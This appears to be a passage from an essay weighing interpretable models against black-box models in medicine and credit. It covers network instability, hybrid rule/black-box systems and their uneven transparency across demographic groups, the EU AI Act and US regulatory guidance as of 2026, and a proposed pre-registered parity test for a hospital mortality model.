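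The networks still disagreed about individual patients. Depending on the combination, between 1.2% and 50% of cases had unstable predictions. This standard is strict, because a case counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagrees with the rest. The networks were "equally valid" only in the sense that the test did not reject equality, even in one breast ultrasound group where their accuracies differed by up to 16 percentage points. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from networks that really were worse.

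Copies of a more accurate network disagreed less often. On eye scans, a larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of cases on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, overall disagreement hardly changed. Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a result that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided that their combined probabilities are well calibrated. By this estimate, two networks with a 10% error rate would disagree on about 10% of patients. Retraining the network could then change more of the hospital's decisions than replacing it with the additive model, which changes 6%.

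As a remedy, Lockfisch and colleagues propose running many networks and sending a case to an expert when too few of them agree. This improved accuracy and stability on the remaining cases, but it can't catch an error that all the networks make.

An interpretable class can also contain many equally good models, so even if a hospital chooses a small tree, some patients' predictions can depend on which tree it picks. But for small trees, the hospital can list nearly all the good models and identify every patient whose prediction depends on the choice. For deep networks, it can only train a sample of the good models.

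### Sending only some cases to a black box

A hospital can use different kinds of model for different patients. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) describes systems that combine an interpretable model with a black box. A gate sends each case to one of the two, and the system's *transparency* is the share of cases sent to the interpretable model.

In one such system for predicting re-arrest, the interpretable part is a list of three rules. Two of them together predict no re-arrest for people aged 30 or over with at most three prior crimes. The other predicts re-arrest for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest makes the predictions for everyone else.

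If the hybrid uses the same black box as the comparator, the two systems can differ only on the cases that the rules handle. With a transparency of t, the hybrid's extra error is

t × (error of the rules − error of the black box), both measured on the cases that the rules handle.

Suppose a hybrid model uses rules for 70% of patients and a black-box network for the rest. If the rules' error rate on their patients is one percentage point higher than the network's would be, the hybrid's overall error rate is 0.7 points higher than the network's. A hybrid can therefore meet a margin that a fully interpretable model misses, especially if the rules handle only easy cases. In experiments by Ferry and colleagues, partly transparent hybrids did as well as a black box alone, and sometimes better.

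The drawback of a hybrid is that some people get a decision they can read and others don't. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, using four kinds of hybrid and data about re-arrest, income and employment. For each model, they calculated the share of each demographic group that the rules handled, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. In several cases the difference was close to 100 percentage points, meaning the rules handled nearly everyone in one group and hardly anyone in another.

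The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. In one method's results on the COMPAS data, African-American defendants were generally less likely than other groups to get a readable decision. Such a gap can arise even when the rules don't mention a group. In the three-rule example, no rule covers anyone under 24, so their decisions all come from the forest.

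Jabbar Zare and colleagues then limited the gap to five points during training. This greatly reduced the gaps on new data and had little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. It often also reduced differences between groups in the predictions themselves. But it did not stop equally accurate hybrids from sending the same person to different parts of the system. The experiments used only three datasets, with random forests as the black box, and the researchers could examine only a sample of the good hybrids.

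### What the law requires as of December 2026

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American guidance on medical devices and bank models requires an organization to look for an interpretable alternative before it deploys a black box.

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include those for credit assessment and many medical devices. Under Article 13, providers must design these systems so that the organizations using them can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". According to Recital 72, users should also be able to understand how a system works, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty by itself. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override their output.

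A provider can try to meet these duties with a black box, instructions and an added explanation. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to Article 13, lists explanation techniques among the practices that help providers comply. Rudin made a similar complaint about the EU's data-protection law, which leaves unclear whether an explanation must be faithful to the model.

The Act comes closest to Rudin's proposal in its rules on technical documentation. Providers must record the reasons for their main design choices and any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. But a provider could write that it chose a neural network for its accuracy without having fitted an interpretable model.

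These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which the National Law Review says include credit assessment
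- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices

If a system is already in use on the relevant date, the Act will generally cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (The original Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.) Some hospitals could therefore install a black-box model before August 2028 and leave it unchanged without having to meet the new duties.

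Companies that follow official EU standards are presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management, so no official standard defined how transparent a system has to be. Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly bought time.

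The relevant document for medical devices in the United States is the FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the FDA wants users and others to understand a device's structure and logic and how to interpret its output. The draft contains only nonbinding recommendations, so it could not require a search for an interpretable model. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency planned to finalize the draft over the following 12 months. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA official Michelle Tarver also said that companies should validate AI in its intended population. A parity test on other patients would not meet that standard.

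The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced American bank regulators' 2011 guidance in April 2026. It treats complexity as a source of risk. It lists comparison with alternative methods as one possible form of testing, and suggests interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models when a model's theory is hard to evaluate. A bank could use a parity test as such a benchmark, but it doesn't have to. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI.

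The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the same guidance and withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. Supporters of Rudin's weaker proposal could then argue that lenders should report how accurate interpretable models are.

### A parity test that a regulator could accept

A regulator that wanted such evidence could require the developer to register a plan before anyone opens the held-out data. For the hospital's mortality model, the plan might contain the following:

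| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Predicting death within 90 days of emergency admission at named hospitals, with a doctor reviewing every prediction |
| Inputs | Only variables that staff record before the prediction |
| Interpretable classes | Points scores with up to 10 items, trees with up to eight endpoints, and additive models with up to 20 terms |
| Check of readability | Doctors work out sample predictions by hand and explain them |
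| Comparators | A deep network, boosted trees and a tabular foundation model, all performing about as well as published models for similar patients |
| Fitting | Each side fits and tunes its own models, and the supporters of interpretable models submit one |
| Margin | One percentage point of error, with the harm calculation behind it |
| Sample | 6,300 new patients |
| Main analysis | Non-inferiority to every comparator at the 2.5% level, with errors clustered by patient |
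| Other results | Error rates by sex, age group and hospital, and the share of patients for whom the models disagree |
| Default | The model that the hospital will use if the result is inconclusive |
| Expiry | A new test after two years, or sooner if the patients or treatments change |

A sample of 6,300 patients gives 90% power against each comparator if the two models are equally accurate and disagree on 6% of them. The chance of passing against all three comparators is then at least 70%. The regulator could ask for a larger sample if it considers that too low.

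An independent body should hold the outcomes and run the analysis once. This prevents either side from adjusting its model after seeing the results.

The plan should also include the randomized study of doctors, because the accuracy comparison doesn't measure how they use a readable model. If that study has not taken place, the hospital should not assume a benefit when it sets the margin.

After an inconclusive result, the regulator could approve the default model for one year, provided the hospital runs both models on every patient. With 20,000 admissions a year, the hospital would see another 6,300 patients in about four months and know their 90-day outcomes three months later. The plan would have to specify this second analysis in advance and divide the permitted false rejection rate between the two analyses. Doctors would act on only one model's predictions, and their treatment could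 change the outcomes used to judge both models. If an ethics committee agreed, the hospital could avoid this bias by withholding the predictions from doctors for a random group of patients and comparing the models on that group.
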